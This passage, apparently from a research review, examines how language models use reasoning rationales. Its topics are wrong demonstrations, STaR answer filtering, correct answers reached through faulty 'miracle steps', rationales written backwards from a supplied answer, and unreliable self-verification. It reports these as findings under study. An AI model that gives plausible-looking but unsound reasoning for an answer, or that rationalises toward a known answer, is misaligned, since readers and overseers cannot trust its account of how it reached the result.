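| Model and task | Self-written set | Demonstrations | Dataset's rationales | Self-written rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | All wrong | 16 | 23.6 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | All wrong | 90 | 32.8 | 36.1 |
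| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | All wrong | 16 | 58.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | All wrong | 90 | 57.4 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | Unfiltered | 16 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | Unfiltered | 128 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | Unfiltered | 16 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | Unfiltered | 128 | 91.2 | 94.4 |

The proposed explanation is that a model understands its own way of reasoning more easily than someone else's. If so, even a stronger model's rationales should help it less than its own. This was true in long prompts. With 128 demonstrations, Qwen3-8B scored 88.5% on number theory using its own rationales and 81.2% using those of the larger Qwen3-14B. With 16 demonstrations, however, it scored 83.6% using its own and 86.3% using the larger model's.

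Chung and colleagues also expected stronger models to benefit less from self-written examples, because they can follow unfamiliar reasoning better. In the main experiment, the advantage of self-written examples was smaller for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-8B. But in the repeat, it was larger for the 14B model at every prompt length, at about 3 to 4.5 points compared with 0.2 to 3 for the 8B model. The results for the two geometry models fit the claim better, but those models come from different families, so I wouldn't put much weight on the trend.

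The success of the all-wrong sets also doesn't show that the errors did no harm. Those sets differ from the dataset's in who wrote them as well as in whether the answers are right. Llama might have done better still with corrected versions of the same rationales, which would have kept the style and removed the errors. "Wrong" also describes only the final answer. A rationale can set up a geometry problem properly, choose a sound method and make a mistake only in the last line, and a model could still learn something from the rest.

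### Do models use the steps at all?

In a test on geometry, Chung and colleagues kept every question and answer but replaced all the rationales with the one from the first demonstration, so the steps matched only the first question. With 16 demonstrations, the replacement made no clear difference. Qwen3-8B scored 57.62% either way, and Qwen3-14B went from 66.17% to 67.01%. With 128, Qwen3-14B fell from 73.07% to 70.56% and Qwen3-8B from 67.01% to 65.76%.

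The team concludes that the models use the procedures in long prompts. Of the test's 479 geometry questions, Qwen3-14B got 12 fewer right and Qwen3-8B got 6 fewer. Qwen3-8B's number theory accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 1.4 points when 128 dataset demonstrations were just reordered, which is more than its drop in geometry. Qwen3-14B's larger drop is somewhat better evidence for the team's conclusion.

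The same figures show that the models also improved without matching steps. Going from 16 to 128 demonstrations raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 9.4 points with the proper rationales and by 8.1 points with the repeated one. For Qwen3-14B, the gains were 6.9 and 3.6 points. Much of the benefit of a long prompt therefore came from something other than the individual procedures, perhaps the question-answer pairs or a clearer idea of the format. Invalid steps can't do much damage to that part of the benefit.

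Cheng and colleagues go further and argue that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations. When they replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX", the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B hardly changed. But accuracy can stay about the same even when many individual answers change. Llama 3.1 8B made 183 mistakes on GSM8K without demonstrations and 182 with eight demonstrations, but it missed only 91 of the same questions both times. Adding the demonstrations corrected 92 answers and spoiled 91 others. Almost any change to a prompt can shift some answers, so this doesn't prove that the model followed the demonstrated steps, but it clearly didn't ignore the examples.

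Models can also learn from demonstrations that contradict their training. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested recent models that take both images and text. With up to 16 demonstrations, the models gave much more probability to the correct answers about images that contradicted what they had learned to expect. As in base-9 addition, the demonstrations supplied something missing from the model's training.

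A stronger model may also recover better from a bad step. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) planted errors in a partly written solution that the model then had to complete. This is a harsher test than putting an error in a demonstration about another question. Across 13 models, arithmetic errors lowered accuracy by 50–60% in the small models and by much less in the large ones. Errors in converting units, like the feet and inches in the wire problem, still lowered mid-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%.

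### Correct examples that mislead

Zhang and colleagues attributed Auto-CoT's trouble with similar questions to errors in the generated rationales. Chung and colleagues found similar trouble with the dataset's own rationales. For each test question, they used the training questions closest to it in meaning or those furthest from it as demonstrations, then averaged the results for five models. Similar questions worked better for sorting bank customers' queries by intent, but on geometry, number theory and the detective novels they did worse than both dissimilar questions and demonstrations chosen without regard to similarity.

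One of their examples shows why. The test question gives a right triangle with shorter sides of 60 and 80, draws a perpendicular line from the right angle to the longest side, and asks for the length of one of the two pieces of that side. The retrieved question also has a diagram of right triangles and asks for a length, but all its triangles have a 60° angle, so its solution halves the longest side twice. That solution is correct, but its method doesn't work on the test question, where the solver needs the triangle's area or the ratios between similar triangles to get the answer, 64.

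Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in reasoning models. They gave five models high-quality rationales written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, for problems closely matched to each test question. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by as much as 35. In one case, the model had to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22. The demonstration used the same digits to make two numbers as close together as possible, and the model copied the idea of splitting the digits into groups that each add up to about 18. The demonstration was correct, but the new problem required a different condition.

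Different comparisons may explain why this looks inconsistent with the rising accuracy that Chung and colleagues report for reasoning models. Wang and colleagues compared a few closely matched examples with none, whereas Chung and colleagues mostly compared long prompts with shorter ones and didn't choose the examples for their similarity. Both results fit the idea that a close match makes a model more likely to copy the example.

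Generated errors therefore only partly explain misleading by similarity. An answer filter would remove the potato demonstration, where the copied step was already wrong, but keep the triangle one, where the step would be wrong only in the new answer. Similarity can also help. In Qin and colleagues' test, related examples improved GPT-3.5's performance on MATH once GPT-4 had supplied the answers.

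### Writing an example or reading it

If a model benefits mainly from writing an example, errors in the example may matter less. Gwak and colleagues found that models did best when they wrote an example and solved the question in one response, and then checked several other explanations for this. When they put the examples GPT-4o had written this way into an ordinary prompt, its accuracy on MATH was 33.7%, compared with 37.9% when it wrote them in the same response as its solution, so better examples can't explain the difference. When GPT-4o had to repeat an example from the prompt before solving the question, it scored 35.9%. Even 50 random letters in place of the example helped Llama 3.3 70B a little. It scored 33.8% on GSM8K with the letters, compared with 32.7% for the question alone and 35.2% when it wrote a real example.

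These main experiments did not ask the models to reason step by step, which probably explains their low scores. When the researchers did ask for it, writing an example helped less. GPT-4o mini scored 76.6% on MATH when it wrote an example, 75.4% without one, and 72.9% when it only read one. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, all three scores were within a point of each other. Writing an example may have helped mostly by letting the models reason before answering, which current reasoning models do anyway. None of these comparisons varied whether the examples were correct, so they offer only indirect evidence about errors.

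### Useful and correct

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define usefulness and correctness separately. A demonstration is correct if its answer is the right one for its question. Its usefulness depends on everything else in the prompt and on the questions that follow:

usefulness = error rate without the demonstration − error rate with it

A positive value means that the demonstration helps. The formula doesn't measure whether the demonstration is correct, and an incorrect demonstration can help while a correct one can fail to.

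Qiu and colleagues found that correct demonstrations can lower accuracy. In one task, the model labeled film reviews as positive or negative after being shown 32 examples. The researchers rewrote some of the examples with a negation, so that "I can say" became "I can't say", and changed the labels to match. Every example was still correct, but accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the level with no examples. The researchers suggest that so many negations lead the model to treat reviews as negated when they are not.

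Wrong solutions can also be useful, especially if the prompt identifies them as wrong. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight example questions, each with one solution labelled incorrect and one labelled correct. On problems drawn from MATH, Llama 3 70B scored 48.4% with these pairs and 43.9% with the correct solutions alone. Adding an explanation of each mistake didn't help further. The method didn't help every model, and the score of Cohere's Command R on GSM8K fell from 63.1% to 60.5%. Labelling the solutions also requires an answer key, so errors still have to be found before the method can use them.

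Test accuracy measures how useful the demonstrations are, and a gain in accuracy is no evidence that they are correct. A developer who used test accuracy to choose between the two sets of geometry demonstrations for Llama 3.1 8B would pick the set in which every answer is wrong. That might be a sensible choice for the prompt, but the developer would still need to check the solutions before showing them to a student or training another model on them.

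## Does a correct final answer show that a generated rationale is sound?

Developers usually discard generated rationales that reach a wrong answer before they train a model on the rest. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a training method built around this filter, and many later methods follow it. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, starts from a large set of questions with known answers and a few worked examples.

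1. With the worked examples in its prompt, the model writes a rationale and an answer for each question.
2. An answer filter keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. If the new rationale ends in that answer, the program keeps it and removes the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.
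4. The developers fine-tune the original model on everything they have kept.
5. The fine-tuned model writes the next set of rationales, and the cycle repeats until accuracy stops rising.

Without the third step, the model would never train on questions it can't yet solve.

The team tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, using CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without the third step and 72.5% with it. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger than GPT-J scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers. These scores are now only of historical interest, but developers still use the method.

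Zelikman and colleagues assumed only that rationales with correct answers are better than those with wrong ones, which doesn't mean that every rationale with a correct answer is sound. Some of GPT-J's rationales contained remarks about the topic that gave no reason for the answer, or just a claim that the question implied it. The team warned that tasks where guessing often succeeds, such as yes-or-no questions, yield many poor rationales, and left open how to filter these out.

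### How many guesses pass the filter

Suppose a model reasons validly on 40% of questions, always gets those right, and guesses at random on the other 60%. With two options, half of the guesses are right, which adds 30% of all questions. The model then gets 70% right, and 30 of every 70 rationales that pass the filter (43%) are unsound. With five options, the lucky guesses add only 12%, so the model gets 52% right and 23% of the surviving rationales are unsound. If v is the share of questions on which the model reasons validly and k is the number of options, then:

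unsound share = ((1 − v) / k) / (v + (1 − v) / k)

The share of unsound rationales rises quickly as questions get harder. If the model reasons validly on only 10% of questions, 64% of the rationales that reach the correct answer are unsound, even with five options. Guesses can also be better than random. Zelikman and colleagues note that simple cues, such as similarity in meaning, bring accuracy on CommonsenseQA to about 30% without any reasoning. In the five-option example, that would raise the unsound share from 23% to 31%.

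Sampling several rationales per question increases the share of unsound ones that are kept. If a developer samples ten per question and keeps one that ends in the right answer, a model that guesses among five options will succeed at least once on 89% of the questions it can't solve. More than half of the kept rationales (57%) would be unsound. The STaR team saw a similar problem when they replaced the third step with more varied sampling. This produced more correct answers reached through incorrect reasoning and consistently worse models, and on addition problems the written working became nonsensical.

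By the same arithmetic, the filter should remove almost all random guesses when answers are open-ended. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guesses would account for fewer than one in 600 of the rationales that pass the filter. But models can also reach a right answer through bad reasoning without guessing at random.

### Faulty routes to right answers

In *Step-KTO* (2025), a model with 8 billion weights answered MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Of its solutions with correct answers, 27.3% contained at least one faulty step, according to another language model used as a judge. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), which used human annotators and olympiad problems, found that logical fallacies and guessing accounted for most errors in flawed solutions.

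Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, hand-sorted cases where a small Qwen3 model, which they had trained with rewards for correct final answers, reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Sometimes an invalid step happened to give the right number, as when someone "simplifies" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Sometimes the error made no difference, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value. The most common fault was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. Many teachers would call that a gap rather than a mistake, so the number of solutions counted as faulty depends on how strict the marker is.

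In the "miracle steps" of the title, the correct result appears abruptly after working that doesn't lead to it. To see where such results might come from, the team had the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some answers during its original training, though they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

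Leading models of 2025 made similar errors. On 32 questions, GPT-5 gave 29 correct answers, 4 of them based on unsound reasoning. A smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, gave 25 correct answers, 12 of them based on unsound reasoning. Those rates are probably much higher than usual, because the team had picked questions on which all of their own model's correct answers were based on unsound reasoning.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the errors matter. Three frontier models each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions. Physicists and language models then searched the 237 solutions for the first false step. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained an error. In 8 of these, the error was in a line of thought that the model later repaired or abandoned. In 7 it was in a side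 remark, and in another 7 it was a calculation slip that didn't change the result. Only the other two lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of these answered a question about whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model argued that the *amplitude* falls and answered "down", which is also correct for the frequency.

So the same set of solutions has an error rate of 16% if every false statement counts, or 1% if only those that the answer depends on count. The lower figure is probably more relevant for training examples, although a model can also learn to imitate errors that don't affect the answer.

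An answer key didn't help other models find flawed reasoning behind correct answers. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to check solutions with and without the correct answer. With the key, the models caught many more errors in solutions with wrong answers. For the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, the average share they caught went from about 52% to 44%, a change that could be due to chance. Answer keys can also be wrong. Of the 99 questions the team reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. On such questions, an answer filter would discard correct solutions and keep ones that make the same mistake as the key.

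Medical reasoning leaves more room for error because the answer may be a single letter, while the rationale makes many separate claims about symptoms and diseases. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on medical exam rationales written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, using only those that reached the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, but the share of reasoning steps that a judge model marked as factually wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. Two clinicians who labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them each found a smaller increase, of about 13 percentage points.

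The error rate rose even on the 784 questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly both before and after training, from 22.1% to 37.5%. The stronger model's own steps had an error rate of only 17.3%, so Qwen3-8B wasn't just copying errors. Jiang and colleagues think it learned to sound like an expert without having the knowledge to get each claim right. However, the much weaker Mistral-7B made fewer faulty steps after the same kind of training.

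### Problems that a program can check

These audits depend on people or language models to judge the steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using artificial word problems called iGSM. The program that generates each problem records which quantities the solver needs and how each depends on the others, so another program can check a rationale step by step. The checking program tests whether the text follows the expected format, each step uses only quantities already defined, these are the right quantities for that step, the arithmetic is correct, and the rationale ends with the requested quantity.

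In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands. The solver has to count one manatee's organs by adding the number of salivary glands to the number of other organs. A rationale that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands gets the same total, but the checker rejects it.

The team trained models with 124 million weights, tiny by current standards, on problems that take up to 15 operations. Every rationale in the training data was valid. On new problems with 15 operations, the main model answered correctly 98.8% of the time, and only 0.5% of its correct answers had invalid rationales. On problems with 23 operations, the hardest in the test, it answered correctly 58.0% of the time, and 31.6% of its correct answers had invalid rationales. Training for twice as long barely changed this.

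Of the 750 invalid rationales behind those correct answers, 352 didn't follow the expected format, so the checker couldn't read them. Some of these may contain good reasoning. Another 384 looked fine and had correct arithmetic but didn't fit the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. If only these 384 count as invalid, about 16% of the correct answers had invalid rationales.

The design of the problems also makes lucky answers more likely. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. This leaves only 23 possible values, and two quantities often have the same one. In 234 of the 750 cases, a step used the wrong quantity but got the right value. In 119 others, a later multiplication by zero erased the mistake.

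Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately damaged rationales. They gave some models rationales from other problems. For others, they shuffled the tokens in the first part of each rationale. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Rationales in training | 1–15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
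| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Everything shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None, answers only | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model with swapped rationales answered about 82% of the familiar problems correctly, although every rationale it wrote was about some other problem. Most of these problems were short enough to solve without written steps, and a model that wrote no rationale did even better, so this result doesn't show that the content of a rationale hardly matters. On longer problems, accuracy with swapped rationales fell to 16–20%, little better than the 15% from always answering zero.

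Shuffling the first 10% of sentences barely hurt performance, even on the hardest problems, yet the checker rejected every rationale this model wrote. However, most of each rationale was still in order, and the shuffled part still contained the relevant names and numbers. With 30% shuffled, the model did much worse than with valid rationales but still far better than with none. A rationale can therefore help a model reach the right answer without being a valid argument for it, but on long problems it has to contain relevant content.

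The authors show that invalid rationales can become common on harder problems even when every training example is valid. They say that an invalid rationale doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally, and that they didn't test whether rationales reflect how the model reached its answers. They also say that applying their figures directly to frontier models would be unwarranted.

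### When the model knows the answer in advance

STaR's third step adds a different risk. A model that has seen the answer can work backwards, choosing steps because they lead to it. The filter can't catch this, because the model was given the correct answer. *HEAL* (2026) warns of rationales that are "merely consistent with the provided answer, rather than logically valid".

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested how training is affected when a model sees the answer before writing its rationale. Qwen3-8B solved 935 mathematics problems twice, first seeing only the problem, then also seeing the answer, with an instruction to write reasoning that arrives at it. Both sets of rationales passed the same check on their final answers, and the team fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set.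 On MATH-500, the copy trained on ordinary rationales scored 95.1%, about the same as before training, while the copy trained on rationales written with the answer in view scored 78.9%. On AIME problems, the first copy scored 71.7% and the second 44.4%.

Rationales written towards a known answer often stated it early. The answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of them, compared with 26.6% of ordinary rationales. A model trained on the rationales with early answers scored 64.2%. Deleting the one line in each where the answer first appeared raised the score to 88.8%. Training on ordinary rationales for the same problems gave 94.0%.

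Showing the model the answer did little harm in itself. The score after training was 90.7% when the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, and 94.3% with a more neutral instruction. Lee and colleagues didn't check whether the individual steps were valid, but a rationale can do harm even if every step is correct, because it can teach a model to start from an answer it won't have when it faces a new problem.

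Three things may explain why supplying the answer helped in STaR. STaR supplied it only for questions the model had failed, and when Lee and colleagues did the same, the loss was 4 points rather than 16. They also found no loss on multiple-choice tests, and STaR's CommonsenseQA test is multiple choice. Finally, STaR's model, GPT-J, was weak, so it may have gained more from seeing any examples of hard questions than it lost from their form. In the medical study, only 4.3% of the training rationales came from prompts that showed the answer, but leaving them out reduced the rise in faulty steps by about a quarter.

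### Does knowing the answer improve the reasoning?

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models reasoned better when they were given the correct answer instead of having to find it. In one task, the models looked for faulty steps in existing solutions. Having the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the effect in the other was tiny. In a second task, the models wrote rationales for questions from four datasets, and an automatic system scored the rationales. With the answer, scores rose for all four models on one dataset of reading questions and fell slightly for all four on GSM8K.

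The experiment supports the claim that giving a model the answer doesn't generally fix flawed reasoning. This is weaker than the team's conclusion that flawed reasoning doesn't come from uncertainty about the answer. The automatic scores measure things like grammar and how closely the steps match the problem text, so a fluent but invalid rationale could score well.

Their remedy, CRAFT, combines several rationales for the same problem. The model writes five, and a program removes steps that contain unusually few of the terms that recur across the rationales. The model then turns each rationale into a diagram of which step supports which. The program merges the five diagrams, drops weakly supported links and puts the remaining steps in order. The model writes a new rationale from this outline, one step at a time.

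CRAFT gave the highest accuracy in seven of eight comparisons with a dozen other methods. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, GPT-5.4-nano scored 63.2% with CRAFT and 57.6% with a simple majority vote. Most of CRAFT's gain seems to come from reorganising and rewriting the solution rather than from agreement between rationales. In a separate run on the same problems, CRAFT scored 60.6% with five rationales and 58.1% with only one, which had no others to agree with. An ordinary chain of thought scored 44.1%.

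CRAFT would probably keep an error that most of the rationales share. Suppose that four of five rationales for the 4-foot wire that has to be cut into 6-inch pieces multiply 4 by 6, while the fifth correctly converts feet to inches. The conversion introduces terms that the others lack, so the program may remove it as an outlier. Even if the program keeps the conversion, it will drop the links between that step and others. Each link gets a weight between 0 and 1 from each rationale that contains it, and the program divides the total by five and drops any link below 0.3. A link found in only one rationale can't score above 0.2.

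Ling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can amplify shared errors on hard problems, and they suggest that generating more rationales would reduce this. More rationales would help if the majority was wrong by chance in a small sample. But if the model misreads the wire problem 80% of the time, generating more rationales will make a wrong majority more likely.

### Why training on answers still works

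A strong objection to the concern about unsound rationales is that training on final answers has produced very good reasoning models. Puduppully and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, with no reward for the content of its reasoning. The developers of Kimi k1.5 also relied largely on whether the final answer was correct.

Smaller experiments show the same benefit. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026), one model writes the reasoning and a second, fixed model uses it to produce the answer. Rewarding the first model only when the answer was right raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four mathematics tests from 46.5% to 64.7%. Also rewarding the quality and usefulness of the reasoning raised it to 69.2%. For the newer Qwen3-4B, which started at 71.2%, neither reward made much difference.

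This works partly because an answer-only reward credits a valid method every time, but a guess among five options only a fifth of the time. Over many questions, training therefore strengthens the valid method more, even though it also rewards some lucky rationales. Such training may even make reasoning sounder on average. In *Step-KTO*, training that labelled whole solutions as good or bad reduced the share of correct solutions with faulty steps from 27.3% to 21.1%. Feedback on individual steps did only slightly better, at 19.9%.

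This doesn't help on questions where the model has no valid method, because the only rationales that can be rewarded there are ones that reach the right answer by luck. Mang and colleagues selected 32 such questions, each of which their small model got right at least once in 32 attempts but never by sound reasoning. On hard tests, a model can reach the correct answer on many more problems than it solves with sound reasoning. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME, the model reached the correct answer at least once on about 58% of them, but it did so with sound reasoning on only 26.7%, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

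The success of these models shows that a model can get better at finding answers even if some rationales in its training data are unsound. It is much weaker evidence that a particular rationale is sound. Puduppully and colleagues cite an experiment by Uesato and colleagues (2022) that measured wrong answers and faulty reasoning separately on grade-school problems. Models trained on final answers gave about as many wrong answers as models trained with feedback on each step, but more of their correct answers came from faulty reasoning. That difference may not matter to a developer who needs only the answers, but it does if the rationales will be used to train another model or explain a diagnosis to a patient.

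## Does asking a model to check its own answer improve the result?

An answer filter needs an answer key, which developers often lack and ordinary users almost never have. The obvious substitute is to ask the model whether its answer is right and have it try again if not. In 2023, several teams reported that this worked well. Stechly and colleagues, who doubted it, cite the claim in "Reflexion" that a model that reflects on its failures can master difficult tasks in a few attempts. "Self-Refine", which describes a method where a model criticises its answer and then rewrites it, made similar claims.

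### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues tested such claims on problems whose answers a short program can check with certainty. These included graph colouring and Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. They also included Blocksworld, in which the solver plans a series of moves to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same kind of problem with unrelated words.

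GPT-4 proposed a solution, then checked it in response to a separate prompt. If it found a fault, it tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version, the program checked each attempt instead and reported only whether it was right. In a third, GPT-4 received only the original question each time, and it kept trying until the program accepted an answer. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100.

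| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks | Program checks, with a record of attempts | Program checks, fresh start each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Self-checking made GPT-4 much worse at graph colouring but better at Blocksworld. On the other two tasks, GPT-4 solved two and four fewer problems with self-checking, but it had solved few without it. The program's verdicts helped on every task, and GPT-4 did about as well when it couldn't see its earlier attempts. The gains therefore came mostly from having several tries and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, and criticism added little.

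Much of the damage came from GPT-4 rejecting right answers. When the team tested its verdicts on 500 colourings, GPT-4 approved only 25 of the 382 wrong ones, but it also rejected 113 of the 118 right ones. In the full procedure, the model then replaces the right answer it rejected with a worse one. In Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated that an expression came to 24 and still marked it wrong.

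### Where the early gains came from

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then use the review to answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, a loss of 13 correct answers in a sample of 200 questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often seem relevant to the question, so asking the model to look for problems may push it towards another option.

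Other teams had reported gains from self-correction on the same datasets. Huang and colleagues found that these teams had used an answer key to decide when to stop, which keeps the model from changing right answers and reveals which answers are wrong. With a key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But each question has only five options, so guessing at random among the untried ones would fix half of the model's mistakes in two rounds and raise its accuracy to about 88%.

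Some comparisons were unfair in other ways. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8K problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses per problem, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. In a task that required a text to include certain words, the original researchers put fuller instructions in the feedback prompt than in the first prompt, and reported that the score rose from 44% to 67% after self-correction. With better instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after correcting itself.

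Both studies tested models from 2023, so the scores are out of date. The studies' methods are still useful for judging newer results, because a gain is weak evidence that self-checking helps if it depends on an answer key, extra computation or a poor first prompt.

### Repairs and new mistakes

A second attempt can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, relates the two with a simple formula:

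change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Llama 3.1 70B first answered about 89% of the yes-or-no reading questions in BoolQ correctly. When it revised its answers, it corrected 35% of the wrong ones and made only 5.4% of the right ones wrong. But because it started with more than eight times as many right answers as wrong ones, it gained 122 correct answers and lost 159.

Revision helps only if the starting accuracy is below R / (R + H), which is about 87% in this case. The more accurate a model is to begin with, the smaller the share of its right answers it can spoil before revision lowers its accuracy. Across 29 open models, Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Zhang also tried five wordings of the request with 11 models on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording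 did the least harm, while more forceful requests to switch answers mainly led the models to spoil more right answers.

Llama 3.1 8B had the biggest gain on GSM8K, 25.5 points, but this only raised its score from 17.4% to 43%. The same model scored between 67% and 82% in the tests by Pushkin and colleagues. Something in the set-up, such as a short limit on the response or a failure to find the answer in it, probably made the first score much lower than it should have been. Some of the gain may have come from overcoming that problem rather than from correcting wrong answers.

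### Measuring what a verifier adds

A developer can also use a verifier without asking for revisions, by generating many answers and discarding those it rejects. The gain that Lu and colleagues use to rate verifiers applies to this procedure, and a developer can calculate it from three rates:

precision = (s × a) / (s × a + (1 − s) × f)

gain = precision − s

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and its verifier accepts 90% of right answers. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 right ones. If its false acceptance rate is 50%, it also accepts 20 of the 40 wrong answers. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is then 54/74, or 73%, which is 13 points above the solver's accuracy. If the false acceptance rate is 80%, the verifier accepts 32 wrong answers, so precision drops to 54/86, or 63%, and the gain is only 3 points.

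The verifier's own accuracy can be misleading because accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one count equally against it. The verifier with the 13-point gain judges 74 of the 100 answers correctly. A stricter one that accepts half of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones judges only 66 correctly. Yet 30 of the 34 answers it accepts are right, so precision is 88% and the gain is 28 points. But it also discards 30 right answers, so the solver needs more attempts.

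A fairly accurate verifier can still have a negative gain. GPT-4's verdicts on the 500 colourings were 72% accurate, but only 5 of the 30 colourings it accepted (17%) were right. In the whole set, 24% were right, so a developer would have done better by picking colourings at random.

Lu and colleagues present the gain as the most a solver could improve if it kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. The real improvement can be much smaller, because on a question the solver always gets wrong, repeated attempts only give the verifier more chances to approve a mistake. Still, when they ran this procedure for up to ten attempts with 144 pairs of solvers and verifiers, the pairs with higher gains tended to improve more.

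### A comparison of 37 models

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The nine benchmarks covered school and competition mathematics, common sense, science, social science, Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, a type of logic puzzle. Their main comparison used 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, all of which had further training after their initial training on text. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

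Answers improved least when a model checked its own work and most when a model from another family checked it. Models that were better at solving problems gained no more from checking themselves than weaker ones did. Their verdicts were more accurate overall, but they also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. They accepted a slightly smaller share of other families' wrong answers. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes.

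This comparison probably makes self-verification look somewhat worse than it is. A strong model gets most of its own answers right, which leaves little to gain from checking them. Many of the answers it judges from other model families come from much weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier to spot. But these differences don't explain the whole pattern. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that when six models were given the same set of wrong answers to questions about medical images, every model was more likely to accept its own.

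Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gained least from self-verification because they already check their work while solving a problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, the mistakes left for a separate check would mainly be ones the model had already missed. The explanation is plausible, but writing "wait" doesn't prove that a model checked anything, and four families are too few to establish a cause.

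Comparing the same Qwen models before and after the later training gives better evidence. That training raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 for Qwen3. In both families, it also raised the rate at which models accepted their own wrong answers and lowered the gain from self-verification. The trained models, especially Qwen3, were better at verifying answers from other model families.

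Verification generally helped more on mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT than on common sense, specialist knowledge and matrix multiplication. A finished Sudoku takes much less work to check than to solve, whereas checking a fact about chemistry requires knowing the chemistry. Even on the tasks that were easier to check, models gained little from verifying their own answers.

### Why another study found gains that grew with scale

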